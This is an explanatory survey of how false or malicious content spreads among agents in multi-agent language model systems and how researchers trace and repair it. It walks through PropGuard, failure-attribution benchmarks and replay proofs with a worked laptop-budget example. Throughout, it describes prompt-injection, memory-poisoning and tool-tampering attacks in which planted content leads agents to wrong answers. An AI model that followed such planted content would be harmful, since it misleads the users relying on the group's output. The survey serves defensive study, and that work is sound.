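# Repairing contaminated agents and their interactions in multi-agent language model systems

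## How contamination spreads between agents and what a repair must restore

A multi-agent language model system is a group of AI agents that divide a task and send each other text. Each agent is a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, running in a loop with tools such as web search. The agents mostly accept each other's messages without checking them, so a false claim or malicious instruction that reaches one agent can spread to the work and stored notes of several others before anyone notices.

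Contamination is false, misleading or malicious content that has entered an agent's working state. It may come from an attacker or from an agent's honest mistake. Filters and monitors try to keep contamination out or catch it early. Repair begins after some agents have used the bad content, and involves deciding what to clean, what to redo and what to leave alone. These decisions will probably come up more often. In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), Anthropic researchers expect interactions between agents to increase soon, and warn that harmless quirks in single agents might compound into bad outcomes for the whole group.

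### Agents, messages and rounds

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a group of this kind that the company offers users. A lead agent plans how to answer a question, saves the plan to memory and creates subagents, which search in parallel and send back condensed findings. The lead agent combines these and may create more subagents. A separate citation agent then matches the claims in the report to their sources. Because the lead agent works largely from what the subagents send, it has much less to read, but it also has a hard time noticing a subagent's mistake.

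Research on attacks and repairs describes these systems more schematically. *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as an underlying model with a role, a memory and a set of external tools. The role is a written job description, such as analyst or reviewer. Memory is text that the system stores and feeds back to the agent later. In each round of work, an agent receives messages, updates its state and writes a response, which other agents then read. *PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes in an agent's state the messages it has received, its memory contents, the results its tools returned and other context for the task. An agent's state may contain a false claim that does not appear in its latest response.

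A directed graph records which agents can send messages to which others. Experimenters mostly use four shapes. In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next, while in a tree, an agent can pass its work to several others. In a star, one central agent exchanges messages with all the rest. A random graph links agents at random. Some systems instead use a mesh, where every agent receives messages from every other.

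### A wrong price in a five-agent team

Suppose a company asks five agents whether it can afford forty new laptops. Searcher S reads a web page that lists the laptop at $900, when it costs $1,200. Analyst A takes the price from S and calculates a total of $36,000. Checker C reads A's work and finds the multiplication correct. Budgeter B looks in the company's accounts and finds $40,000 available for equipment. Writer W merges what A, B and C have sent and reports that the purchase fits the budget, although the laptops would actually cost $48,000.

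S is the source, the earliest contaminated state in the chain. A, C and W are downstream of S because each used S's price, either directly or through another agent's work. They are also infected agents, because what they received misled them, though nobody attacked them. B is clean because its figure is right and never depended on the price. A dependency graph has an arrow from each agent's work to whatever used it (here S to A, A to C, then A, B and C to W). The downstream closure of S is everything that can be reached from S along the arrows, which here means A, C and W.

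The wrong price could have reached S in several ways. Zhou and colleagues study attackers who tamper with an agent's instructions, memory or tools. But the error may also have arisen without an attacker. The page may be out of date, S may have misread it, or S may have hallucinated the price, meaning that it produced one with no basis. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, count hallucinations and stale project information among the ordinary causes of such errors. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) deals only with errors that arise without an attacker, and follows single factual claims through a sequence of agents in which each one's output becomes context for the next.

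C did not catch the mistake because A's total was consistent with A's evidence, and C had no separate information about the price. Xie and colleagues distinguish a factuality error, which contradicts the facts of the task, from a faithfulness error, which contradicts or goes beyond the evidence the agent was given. A's total is only a factuality error, so a checker that compares A's output with A's inputs will pass it.

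*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists the conditions under which a local error becomes shared: agents treat messages from their peers as premises, repetition adds social support, and the system stores unverified claims and reuses them. The laptop team already meets the first two conditions, because W receives the same total from A and C. It will meet the third if it files the report for use next year.

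An agent can depend on the price without stating it in its output. Xie and colleagues define an agent as having adopted a false claim if its output implies the claim, or if its conclusion would fail if the claim were removed from its context. W's statement that the purchase fits the budget depends on the $900 price but includes no price, so a search of the transcripts for "$900" would miss it.

### How far contamination travels

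Wang (2026), in *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, measured how contamination spread along a chain of four agents called Planner, Executor, Specialist and Validator. All four ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, with different instructions and separate working contexts. Wang injected contamination, such as a false fact or a planted preference, only at the Planner, and ran each of five scenarios 20 times without any protection. Another language model judged whether each agent's output reflected the injected content. The contamination reached the final output in 75 of the 100 runs and showed in all four agents in 39.

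The count rose at every stage:

| Agent | Runs with contaminated output (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Planner | 40 |
| Executor | 47 |
| Specialist | 72 |
| Validator | 75 |

Contamination appeared somewhere in 78 runs, and only three of those ended with a clean final output. The Planner's output was contaminated in 40 runs, and in 39 of those every later agent's output was contaminated as well. So in at least 35 runs, the final output was bad even though the Planner's output had looked clean. The injected content was presumably in the Planner's state, or in something the agents shared, and appeared only in later outputs. The agent called Validator had the worst record of the four.

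The exact percentages deserve some caution because the scenarios were synthetic. Wang also advises reading the rates as relative comparisons, since the judging model is not fully independent of the models in the wider study. It may have misjudged some of the runs in which the Planner looked clean. Results from a 2024 model are also a poor guide to how often a current one would accept a planted claim. The growth in contamination along the chain is the more useful finding, and it fits what Xie and colleagues saw elsewhere.

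Researchers planted one false but plausible notice, that a data source had moved, in the instructions of the first agent in six widely used frameworks for building agent teams. In chains, the error advanced one agent at a time. In stars, it spread sharply once the central agent adopted it, and in meshes contamination was almost immediate. Every agent ended up infected in five of the six frameworks, including some with explicit reviewer roles. In the two star-shaped frameworks, an error that began at the centre reached every agent, while one that began at an outer agent infected 9.7% of agents in one framework and 15.9% in the other.

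Xie and colleagues fit a simple model to this behaviour, borrowed from the study of epidemics. Let p be the probability that an agent relies on the false claim in one round. In the next round it is

p′ = (1 − δ)p + (1 − p)[1 − ∏(1 − βq)]

where q is the same probability for an agent that sends it messages, and the product ∏ runs over all such senders. β is the chance that a sender who holds the claim passes it on in a given round, and δ is the chance that an agent drops the claim. The product term is the reason repetition is dangerous. If β were 0.5, hearing the wrong total from A alone would infect W half the time, and hearing it from both A and C would infect W three times in four. The model treats the two messages as independent attempts, even though C knows nothing about the price that it did not get from A.

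The fitted values of β ranged from 0.37 in the mesh to 0.92 in the chain, and those of δ from 0 to 0.025, so agents hardly ever dropped the error on their own. These δ values may slightly understate agents' ability to recover, because the notice stayed in the first agent's instructions throughout and could keep passing the error to the others. Even so, waiting for the group to correct itself looks like a bad plan.

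Waiting also makes the eventual repair larger. In a workflow with architect and quality-assurance roles, Xie and colleagues counted the rounds of erroneous material that had accumulated before someone intervened. The count was 1.0 when the intervention came at step 2 and 3.9 when it came at step 6. By step 6, later agents had built on the error, so a correction conflicted with a body of work that was consistent with the error.

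### What a repair should achieve

The first aim of a repair is to give the company in the example a correct answer now. W should report that the laptops cost $48,000 and exceed the budget. An editor could make this correction by changing a few words in the report, and that might be enough if nobody ever used these agents again.

Somebody will usually use the agents again, so a repair should also leave no contaminated state behind. S's notes still contain the $900 and A's spreadsheet the $36,000. If such errors remain, they can return with the next task, and infected agents can keep spreading them even after a defence has dealt with the original attacker. Current outputs are an unreliable check for leftover contamination. When Wang planted an unwanted instruction in GPT-4o-mini, none of five test conversations showed any sign of it at the moment of injection, but all five did twenty turns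 later.

Wiping the whole team and starting over would remove the leftovers if the page S reads has since been corrected, but it would also throw away B's correct work. A repair should therefore keep clean work, which Yan and colleagues also aim to do with their method. Redoing that work costs money. Anthropic reports that its multi-agent systems use about fifteen times as many tokens (the units of text for which model providers charge) as ordinary chats, and that restarting a long job from the beginning is expensive and frustrating for users. W's report is harder to repair because it mixes B's correct budget with A's false total, and a good repair has to separate them.

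Researchers have proposed three main responses. Source repair with replay, Yan and colleagues' approach, cleans S's state and then re-runs A, C and W in their original order, so that each works from the corrected price. Individual correction, which Zhou and colleagues use on infected agents, finds the affected agents and rewrites the output or state of each one separately, without re-running the chain. Cutting off removes a suspect agent from the team, or blocks its messages, and lets the others finish without it. All three act on the agents and their messages. They will not cancel an order that W has already placed with a supplier, because the order is a side effect, meaning a change outside any agent's own state.

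### How experiments score a repair

The experiments report the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of agents that end up behaving maliciously or wrongly, so lower is better. They also report the defense success rate of the whole system (MDSR), which is the share of tasks on which the group still gives the right or safe result. Zhou and colleagues count a defense as successful if the majority of agents give the correct answer (for attacks through prompts and memory) or resist the attack (for attacks through tools).

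If an attack makes two of five agents answer a multiple-choice question wrongly, ASR on that task is 40%, but the task still counts as a success for MDSR because the other three agents were right. MDSR can therefore be perfect while a fair amount of contamination remains, so the two numbers should be reported together. In an undefended chain under prompt attack, Yan and colleagues measured an ASR of 52.0% and an MDSR of 46.7% on commonsense questions after three rounds. The same kind of attack gave 24.7% and 75.0% on mathematics problems. ASR counts wrong answers as well as malicious ones, so it may include mistakes that the model would have made without an attack.

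Majority scoring does not fit the laptop team very well, because its members do different jobs and do not vote, and one infected writer is enough to spoil the result. It suits the benchmark tasks, where every agent works on the same question, but it probably overstates the success of a repair that leaves one crucial agent contaminated.

MDSR also counts only tasks that contain contamination, so an MDSR of 90% means that the group succeeded on nine in ten attacked tasks. It does not measure how a defence affects tasks without an attack, where a false alarm may cause it to rewrite or block an uncontaminated agent.

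## Tracing contamination back to its source

The company in the laptop example sees only W's report. To fix the contamination at its source, someone has to trace W's conclusion back through A's total to the page that S read. This requires a record of what each agent received and used, and a way to search that record, because a long job can contain too many steps to read through.

### What the system must record

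Failures are easier to trace when the record includes what each agent received as well as what it wrote. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems and had a language model agent look for the step at which each run went wrong. The full record held the agents' instructions, the complete input and output of every step, and the raw log of any tool call. With the full record, the investigating agent identified the right step in 30% of runs. This fell to 19% without the inputs, and to 17% without the inputs or the background information about the system. Its accuracy in identifying the responsible agent fell proportionally less, from 66% to 54%.

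The laptop team's outputs alone don't show whether A's $36,000 came from a wrong price or an arithmetic error, but A's input does. Chen and colleagues reviewed the 184 failures in an older benchmark that records only outputs, and judged that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of them.

Capturing inputs is fairly easy, and two methods do it without changing the agents. Chen and colleagues put a thin layer of software between the agents and their model provider, which copies every request and response. *AgentTether* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) patches the library functions through which an agent calls its model.

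It is harder to record what an agent used than what it received. W received messages from A, B and C, but nothing in its input shows which of them it relied on. In *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) have the program that runs the agent attach to each step the identifiers of the memories, claims and tool results that the step cites. This gives better evidence of dependence than a message log, but only for agents built to record these identifiers. The paper does not try to infer missing links from ordinary text logs.

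### Two ways to draw the dependency graph

Yan and colleagues' PropGuard builds a graph with one node for each agent in each round, so eight agents working for three rounds give 24 nodes. Some arrows connect an agent's state in one round to its state in the next. The rest connect a sender to a recipient that uses the message in the following round.

The graph has two views with the same nodes and arrows. In the first, each node holds only the agent's response, which takes little compute to process and often shows that something is wrong. In the second, each node holds the agent's full state, including messages, memory and tool results. The full-state view matters more for finding a source. When Yan and colleagues removed it, the attack success rate after repair rose from 18.3% to 33.7% for prompt attacks on commonsense questions, and from 7.7% to 25.7% for memory attacks. Removing the response-only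 view raised these rates less, to 25.3% and 14.0%.

Wang and colleagues draw a finer graph for a single agent with a lasting memory. Its nodes are user inputs, memory records and individual steps, such as a claim, a plan, a tool call or an answer. Each arrow has a type, for example that a claim cites a tool result or that one memory derives from another. Some arrows record the order of the steps, but they ignore these when they trace contamination, because coming after a contaminated step is no evidence of being affected by it.

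The two graphs can connect the same events differently. Suppose S looks up delivery times in the round after it reads the wrong price. PropGuard's graph places the delivery times downstream of the price because the same agent produced both. The typed graph does so only if S used the price to find them. PropGuard's assumption is defensible, since an agent's earlier work usually stays in its context and may influence its later work without being cited. But it makes the downstream closure grow quickly. In one worked case in Yan and colleagues' paper, an attacker can message all seven other agents, so everything all eight agents did in the next two rounds is downstream of its first response.

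If an arrow is missing, a repair can overlook contaminated agents. Without the arrow from S to A, the downstream closure of S is empty, so cleaning S's notes would leave A, C and W working from the old price. A search backwards from W would also stop at A and blame the wrong agent. A spurious arrow can make a repair redo correct work. For example, if order counted as dependence and B happened to look up the budget after A finished, a repair would redo B's work, which costs money and gives B another chance to make a mistake. A missing arrow is probably more dangerous, because the contamination stays in place while the repair looks complete.

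### PropGuard's search

Yan and colleagues first give every node a risk score p between 0 and 1. They compute the scores with a graph neural network, which combines each node's features with those of its neighbours. Its only input is the responses. They trained it to detect nodes they had corrupted at random, then on simulated attacks with the contaminated nodes labelled. The three nodes with the highest scores become starting points, with ties going to the node from the earlier round. Varying the number of starting points from one to five made a modest difference. One already worked well, and the gains levelled off as more were added.

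An inspector, the small language model Qwen3.5-4B, then explores outwards from each of the three starting nodes. It receives the full state of nearby nodes (those within two arrows, in one of the worked cases). At each step it either adds one neighbouring node to a suspicious region or stops. Adding a node brings that node's neighbours into view. The inspector can follow arrows in either direction, because getting from an infected agent back to a source requires moving against them. Its instructions treat missing a compromised node as worse than including an uncompromised one. Once all three explorations are finished, PropGuard merges the resulting regions.

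Yan and colleagues trained the inspector by reinforcement learning, with this reward for a finished region H:

R(H) = λ₁ · F1(H, Z) + λ₂ · Σ (p(v) − γ)

Z is the set of nodes that were actually contaminated, which the researchers knew because they had simulated the attack. F1 combines precision (the share of nodes in H that belong to Z) with recall (the share of Z that H includes). If four nodes are contaminated and the inspector picks five, three of them correctly, precision is 0.60, recall is 0.75 and F1 is 0.67. The sum runs over every node v in H and subtracts a fixed penalty, γ, from each node's risk score. If γ were 0.5, a node with a risk score of 0.9 would add 0.4 to the sum and one with a score of 0.2 would subtract 0.3. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ balance the terms, and the F1 term is meant to have the most influence. For each starting node, the training procedure samples eight searches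 and reinforces those that score better than the rest of the group.

The reward counts all contaminated nodes equally, although the repair depends much more on some than on others. Suppose there are ten contaminated nodes and one of them is the source, which matters most to the repair. An inspector that finds only the other nine has perfect precision and a recall of 0.9, for an F1 of 0.95, so it gets nearly the full reward.

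The suspicious region is only a hypothesis, so another model (GPT-4o-mini in the experiments) checks whether each node's state is harmful. If it is, the model also records the kind of harm and whether it came mainly from a message, a tool, a memory or the agent itself. PropGuard drops the harmless nodes and keeps the arrows that connect the harmful ones. It treats any remaining node with no incoming arrow as a source, and the repair cleans the sources first. By comparison, the detector in Zhou and colleagues' INFA-Guard sorts agents into attackers and infected agents.

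This rule can miss a source that is downstream of another. Suppose A receives the wrong price and also has a poisoned memory that puts the order at thirty laptops. Because S is harmful and has an arrow to A, A does not count as a source, so cleaning S and re-running A would leave the poisoned memory in place. The diagnosis might catch this by tracing A's error to memory and dropping the arrow from S, but it records only one main origin for each node, and A has two.

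### How well the search works

To test the inspector, Yan and colleagues replaced it with simpler ways of choosing nodes and left the risk scores, diagnosis and repair as they were. These are the ASRs on the random graph after repair, in percent:

| How the search chooses nodes | Prompt attack (commonsense questions) | Tool attack | Memory attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 45.3 | 48.3 | 45.7 |
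| A neighbouring node at random | 38.0 | 32.7 | 34.3 |
| Breadth-first (all near neighbours, then further ones) | 33.7 | 27.3 | 30.0 |
| The highest-scoring nodes anywhere | 31.0 | 24.0 | 27.3 |
| Greedy (the highest-scoring neighbour) | 27.3 | 18.7 | 21.0 |
| Trained inspector | 18.3 | 7.3 | 7.7 |

The greedy search uses the same risk scores as the inspector, so the inspector's advantage comes from reading the nodes' contents and learning when to stop. The gap is widest for tool and memory attacks, where the attack success rate is more than twice as high under the greedy search as under the inspector. Yan and colleagues trained the inspector only on random graphs, but it also worked on chains, trees and stars.

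They also checked the predicted sources against the agents they had attacked. They describe recall as consistently high across attack types and F1 as reasonable, which suggests that PropGuard finds most true sources but also flags some nodes that aren't sources. They report accuracy over all nodes too, but it is less informative because a method that never flags anything would be 87.5% accurate if three of 24 nodes were sources.

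In one memory attack in the paper, the search recovers from a bad start. Eight agents discussed whether light fixtures are a fixed asset. They are, but three of the agents had poisoned memories saying otherwise. The right answer won the vote five to three in the first round and lost by the same margin in the next two. The risk scorer scored all eight agents near zero in the first round. In the last round, it scored three honest agents between 0.989 and 0.998 and the real attackers between 0.817 and 0.839. The search therefore started from three nodes that all belonged to honest agents, two of which were still giving the right answer.

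The inspector still reached all three attackers by following the arrows and reading what the agents had written, but it took in 20 of the 24 nodes along the way. The diagnosis cleared four of these and kept 16. Only 13 of the 24 responses were wrong, so at least three of the nodes it kept contained the correct answer. PropGuard identified the three real sources but also flagged an honest agent's first response. This false alarm led to one unnecessary regeneration, and all eight agents answered correctly after the repair. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with a current model would probably reduce such mistakes.

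### When the search misses the true source

A missed source does more damage than a false alarm. Suppose the diagnosis clears S because S reported the price exactly as the page gave it. A is then the earliest harmful node, so it becomes the source under PropGuard's rule. The repair discards A's response and generates a new one, but A's input still contains S's message with the $900 price. A multiplies again and gets $36,000. C and W then redo their work from the same wrong total, so the repair changes nothing. The diagnosis could easily clear A as well, just as C did.

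The benchmarks may understate this problem, because a model that already knows an answer can sometimes regenerate it correctly despite a misleading message. Most models know what a fixed asset is, and in the light-fixtures case the regenerated responses gave the standard accounting definition. But no model knows what a particular shop charges for a laptop this week, so A cannot use its own knowledge to correct the false price.

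If PropGuard's diagnosis shows that a supposed source was contaminated by a message, the real source must lie further back, and the sender should be re-examined. Yan and colleagues' published algorithm goes from the source rule to the repair without making this check, though it would be easy to add. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a design that would suit this check, in which an investigating model moves backwards along arrows that show what each step inherited and can open the original log entries behind any node.

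Sometimes the source is not in the record. If S had taken the price from a note it wrote last month, a graph of this month's work would begin with the note. Wang and colleagues explicitly start tracing from a faulty memory when nothing in the recorded run produced it. Starting there is enough to find what the note affected this month, but other notes from last month's session may contain the same error.

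### Failure attribution and its benchmarks

Researchers have studied a broader version of this problem under the name failure attribution. Given the log of a failed run, a method has to name the agent and the step responsible, whether or not anyone planted anything. The usual target is the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, write it as

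i* = min{ i : Z(τᵢ) = 0 }

where τᵢ is the run as it would have gone with step i corrected, and Z is 1 for failure and 0 for success.

The decisive error is often the source of the contamination, but Liao and colleagues warn that the step where an error starts to spread need not be the decisive one. Definitions also differ. Chen and colleagues' rule moves the blame to a later agent if that agent had the job of catching the mistake and failed to. If the company had told C to verify prices, the rule would attribute the failure to C. This makes sense for deciding which agent to improve, but it would misdirect a repair, because correcting C's work leaves the $900 in S's notes.

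*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, the first benchmark for identifying the agent and step that caused a failure, with failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. The best method at the time identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. Long logs were especially hard. *Scope Delineation Before Localization*, by Sun, Li and colleagues, reports that the logs from hand-built systems average 50 steps. They asked GPT-4o to shortlist suspicious steps and then decide which step caused the failure. This method found the right step in 27.8% of those logs and in 33.3% of the shorter logs from automatically generated systems.

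The best recent results are in *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). A language model builds a dependency graph of the run and marks suspicious steps. It then traces where each one got its information and what it affected, before choosing the step at fault. With GLM-5.2, a recent open-weight model, this method found the exact step in 52.7% of Who&When cases and the right agent in 72.3%. When three recent models were simply given the whole log and asked for the step at fault, they found it in only 14.7% to 17.9% of cases, hardly better than in 2025. But they came within three steps of it about as often as DeFA did, in 61% to 73% of cases against 69% to 72%. So the graph seems to help mostly with picking the exact step from the few around it. A repair needs that precision, since A is only one step away from S.

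Scores are much higher on a newer benchmark, *Who&When Pro*, which contains 12,326 failed runs. These were made by replaying the beginning of a successful run exactly and then injecting an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark keeps only the cases where the error turned success into failure, so the label has a causal basis. On 300 of the text runs, Deng and colleagues found the exact step of the error 80.3% of the time.

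Some of that improvement may come from how the benchmark is built. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple word-based classifier that looks at one step at a time, so it cannot compare a claim with earlier evidence. In two of the benchmark's eight text systems, it picked out the faulty step in 95% to 100% of runs. The injected errors evidently read differently from the agents' ordinary reasoning. On another benchmark, which mixes injected errors with agents' own mistakes, the method with the best overall score found 78% of the injected errors and 31% of the natural ones. Xu and Gao caution that the two groups also contain different kinds of task, which may account for part of the gap.

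PropGuard could have a similar weakness, because Yan and colleagues trained and tested it on simulated attacks. In one prompt-attack case, the risk scorer gave each of the three attackers 1.000 in the first round and every honest agent 0.000. The scorer may have learned how simulated attackers write. S's misreading of a web page would not be written in that style, so it would probably get a low score.

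### Tracing without attack labels

AgentTrace and AgentTether trace failures of any kind, and neither needs examples of attacks. *AgentTrace* (Wang, 2026) uses no language model during debugging. It draws arrows from each of an agent's actions to the next, from sending a message to receiving it, and from producing a piece of data to using it. It then collects every step upstream of the visible error and ranks these steps by a weighted score. On 550 synthetic failures, it ranked the true cause first in 94.9% of cases, compared with 68.5% for GPT-4 reading the whole log, and took 0.12 seconds per trace instead of 8.3.

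Position in the run carries 70% of the weight in that score, and ranking by position alone puts the true cause first in 87.3% of cases. The synthetic failures make this easier than it should be, since 60% of the planted bugs were in the second or third step. Wang replies that early mistakes do more damage in deployed systems too. That is plausible, but a run where contamination enters late, such as when an agent reads a poisoned page near the end of its work, would be a harder test.

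Zhao and colleagues built AgentTether for single agents that use tools. It divides a run into units, each containing the agent's observation, reasoning, action and result. It links consecutive units, as well as units that share something, such as a record or an error. One detector, trained on 21,143 successful runs, flags behaviour that looks abnormal, and a second looks for anomalies within the current run. AgentTether then uses a language model to diagnose the cause.

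Zhao and colleagues' study of failed banking tasks shows why the last visible error is a poor place to look for the source of a failure. In 78 failures where the agent took a wrong action or omitted a required one, the first such mistake came before the final required step in 79% of cases. The median distance between the two was four required steps, and the longest was 26. The study evaluates AgentTether by how many failed tasks succeed after it diagnoses them and guides new attempts, rather than by whether it names the right step. That success rate was 59% of 83 failed banking tasks with Qwen3.7-max and 65% of 86 with GPT-5.4. Both rates depend on the guidance as well as the tracing.

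Other methods trace the failure backwards along the dependency graph, from the failed output to the nodes that contributed to it. *From Noisy Traces to Root Causes* (2026) describes a method that keeps only the steps from which data or control could have reached the failure, and discards those that merely came earlier. In *GraphTracer* (2025), a node is a root cause if correcting its information, and carrying the correction through everything that depends on it, would remove the failure. This definition comes closest to what a source repair needs, because it almost describes the repair. The surest test is to try the repair. When Chen and colleagues let their investigating agent re-run the system from a suspected step, its step accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3%.

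### Failures with no single source

All of these accuracy figures assume that each failure has one right answer or, in some cases, a short list of them. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked the faulty steps in 289 logs, and they differed in up to about 60% of cases. The paper argues that scores on Who&When are low partly because each failure has a single label, so other reasonable answers are counted as wrong.

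Much of this disagreement seems to concern strategy. In their example, one analyst thinks the agents should have searched the web first, and another thinks writing code first was acceptable. Contamination is less open to interpretation. People can argue about whether C should have checked the price, but the $900 figure entered the team's work at a particular point, and anyone with a good enough record can find that point.

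Some failures have several causes. *EDGE* (2026) treats a failed run as a series of errors in which earlier ones make later ones more likely. Of the 28 cases where AgentTrace did not rank the true cause first, 12 had more than one plausible cause. Liao and colleagues look separately for loops, in which agents keep trying the same thing without progress, because such a failure need not follow any path through the dependency graph.

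When a failure involves two errors, correcting only one may not fix it. Suppose B had also misread the accounts and reported a budget of $50,000. Correcting only S's price gives a total of $48,000, which still appears to fit the budget. Correcting only B's budget leaves a total of $36,000 against $40,000, which also appears to fit. Because neither correction alone fixes the report, this failure has no decisive error by the usual definition. PropGuard's rule could still return both S and B, since neither has a harmful node before it, provided that the search reached both and the diagnosis recognised both figures as false.

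## Cleaning the source and replaying what depended on it

Once the search has identified S as the source, the repair can begin. Yan and colleagues describe its steps for PropGuard.

### PropGuard's repair procedure

For each source, a language model (GPT-4o-mini in the experiments) applies one of three operations, depending on the main origin of the harm that the diagnosis recorded:

- If the harm came from the agent itself, for example because an attacker planted an instruction in its prompt, the model ignores the agent's response and writes a new one from the task description.
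- If it came from memory, the model removes the planted passages, keeps the memory that belongs to the task and writes a new response.
- If it came from a tool, the model discards the tool's output and writes a new response without it. It can also request another call to the tool if the task needs one.

No operation addresses harm that arrived in a message. Every operation ends with a new response, because other agents read the response. The repair model writes it instead of asking the original agent to try again. The model is instructed not to mention the attack or quote anything it has removed. It may look at the other agents' responses, but it is warned that these could be contaminated too.

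PropGuard then computes the downstream closure of the sources:

D = { u : v ⇝ u for some source v }

v ⇝ u means that a path of arrows leads from v to u. PropGuard follows the arrows through the whole dependency graph, including parts that the search never visited, so D includes infected agents that the search missed if they are downstream of a source that it found. Missing an infected agent therefore harms the repair much less than missing a source.

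Finally, PropGuard replays the nodes in D in time order. Each agent receives the new messages from agents whose work has changed and the original messages from everyone else.

### Repairing the laptop team

S's wrong price came from a tool, so the repair model discards what S read on the web page. The repair model cannot infer the shop's price, so it requests another call to the tool. If the page now shows the correct price, S's new response gives $1,200, and PropGuard replays A, C and W.

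A runs first and calculates a total of $48,000. C then checks the multiplication. W runs last, using B's original message and new messages from A and C, and reports that the laptops are $8,000 over budget. The repair redoes the work of four agents and keeps B's.

The order matters because W would otherwise merge the old total of $36,000 into its new report. C has to run again even though its verdict stays the same, because its state still contains the old total, which C could pass on in a later task.

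If the page still lists $900, calling the tool again brings the contamination back. PropGuard's request for another call does not prevent this. Someone has to point S to a better page or supply the price by hand.

### A case with eight agents and three attackers

The laptop team has few connections, so the repair stays small. Yan and colleagues' main worked example has many more connections. Eight agents discussed a multiple-choice question about the "appeal to joy" fallacy for three rounds. The correct answer, A, describes arguing that someone should do something because it will make them happier. Three of the agents received injected prompts to argue for D, which is about doing something so that other people will like you.

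The attackers won the argument quickly. In the second round, the only agent still answering A was an attacker, which kept the right letter while arguing that D was highly plausible. PropGuard identified the three attackers' first responses as the sources. The table shows what happened to the 24 agent states (eight agents in three rounds), by Yan and colleagues' communication graph:

| Round | Votes before repair | Cleaned | Replayed | Kept | Votes after repair |
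|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 for A, 3 for D | 3 | 0 | 5 | 8 for A |
| 2 | 1 for A, 7 for D | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 for A |
| 3 | 8 for D | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 for A |

PropGuard's repair redid 19 of the 24 states, or 79%. It cleaned three, the number Yan and colleagues stress, and replayed another 16. It kept only the first answers of the five honest agents, which they gave before hearing from anyone else, because every later state depended on an attacker's output.

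The share of work that survives repair falls as the conversation gets longer. If k of N agents are sources in the first round, and their influence reaches every agent by the second, a repair after T rounds can keep only N − k of the N × T states. With eight agents, three of them sources, it can keep five of 24 states after three rounds and five of 80 after ten. In a dense team, source repair with replay therefore soon saves little work compared with starting over.

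Fewer states need replaying when agents are more sparsely connected. In the light-fixtures case, where the agents formed a tree, PropGuard cleaned four states, including the false alarm, and replayed 12 more. It left the other eight untouched. Six of those eight belonged to two agents that received nothing from the contaminated part of the tree in any round.

### Keeping a compromised agent clean during the replay

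The replay in the fallacy case re-runs the three attackers as well as the honest agents. If the attackers' injected prompts are still in place, they should argue for D again in the second round and contaminate the replay. Yan and colleagues instead report that all eight agents answer A in every round.

It is not clear why. Yan and colleagues write that the repair neutralises the injected prompts by regenerating the attackers' first responses, and they mention suppressing instructions as a possible operation. But their instructions to the repair model only let it change a response, a memory or a tool result, and none of these changes removes an injected prompt. The replay may have run the attackers with clean prompts, or seven other agents arguing for A may have been enough to persuade them, which would be a much weaker protection.

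After a memory attack, the repair model returns a cleaned memory, and if the system stores it, the agent will read the clean version in later rounds. Tool attacks are more like prompt attacks, because an agent that calls a tampered tool in round two will get tampered results again, even if round one was repaired.

Before the replay starts, anyone using this method should therefore clean everything the agent will read again. That means restoring its prompt from a trusted copy, saving the cleaned memory, and replacing or blocking the bad tool. Otherwise, the repair corrects one response but leaves its cause in place.

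### Why deleting the source is not enough

Deleting only the $900 from S's notes would take less work, but could leave its effects elsewhere. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (Yao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examines what this kind of deletion leaves behind in a single agent with a long-running session. By the time somebody asks for the deletion, the agent may have written the content into a summary or planned a tool call around it. Deleting the memory record doesn't change either of these, or the content's effect on the model's cache, which stores calculations about text the model has already processed so that it need not process that text again.

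Yao and colleagues propose a strict standard for a repair. Afterwards, the agent should behave like a twin that never saw the content. They describe the agent's run as

Rₜ = F(Rₜ₋₁, oₜ)

where Rₜ is the agent's state after step t and oₜ is what it receives from outside at that step, such as a user's message or a tool result. F stands for the model and the software around it. The unwanted content, z, first arrives at step τ, and the run has lasted T steps so far. The twin starts in the same state and receives the same inputs, except that z is missing from step τ. Call the twin's state R*ₜ. A repair is exact if it turns R_T into R*_T. If the model chooses its words partly at random, the standard is that the repaired agent and the twin have nearly the same probabilities of doing any given thing in future.

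An agent that never mentions z but still acts on it fails this standard. So does one that has lost correct information along with z, because the twin would still have that information. The laptop team needs a correct price rather than a missing one, so the definition must change slightly to have the twin read $1,200 at step τ, where the real S read $900. The proofs also hold for this twin.

### What replay can guarantee

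Yao and colleagues first prove that the agent and its twin share a prefix, meaning that Rₜ = R*ₜ for every step before τ. Both start in the same state and receive the same inputs until then, so each step has the same result. A repair can keep all the work done before τ.

Their taint lemma covers every step from τ onwards. Each of these steps reads the agent's whole state, which z may have influenced. Some of what they produce may still be clean, but we can't be certain of that from the record unless someone can show which parts of the state a step used.

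The lemma is conservative, but an experiment suggests that this is justified. When Yao and colleagues removed only the words of z from the cache, z still leaked in up to 93% of episodes, because the model had processed the surrounding text with z in its context. The agent's actions also differed more from the twin's than they did with no repair.

The splicing theorem says how to reach the twin's state. The repair restores a saved state from before τ, removes z from the input at step τ and re-runs the steps from there. The result is exactly R*_T if three assumptions hold:

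1. The model is deterministic, or the replay uses the same random choices.
2. Every input after τ is what the twin would have received.
3. The agent has made no lasting changes to the outside world since τ, so the replay can restore its surroundings as well.

The proof is by induction. The prefix result shows that the restored state is the same as the twin's. If the replay applies the same function as the twin to the same state and input, it must produce the twin's next state, and the same holds for each later step up to T.

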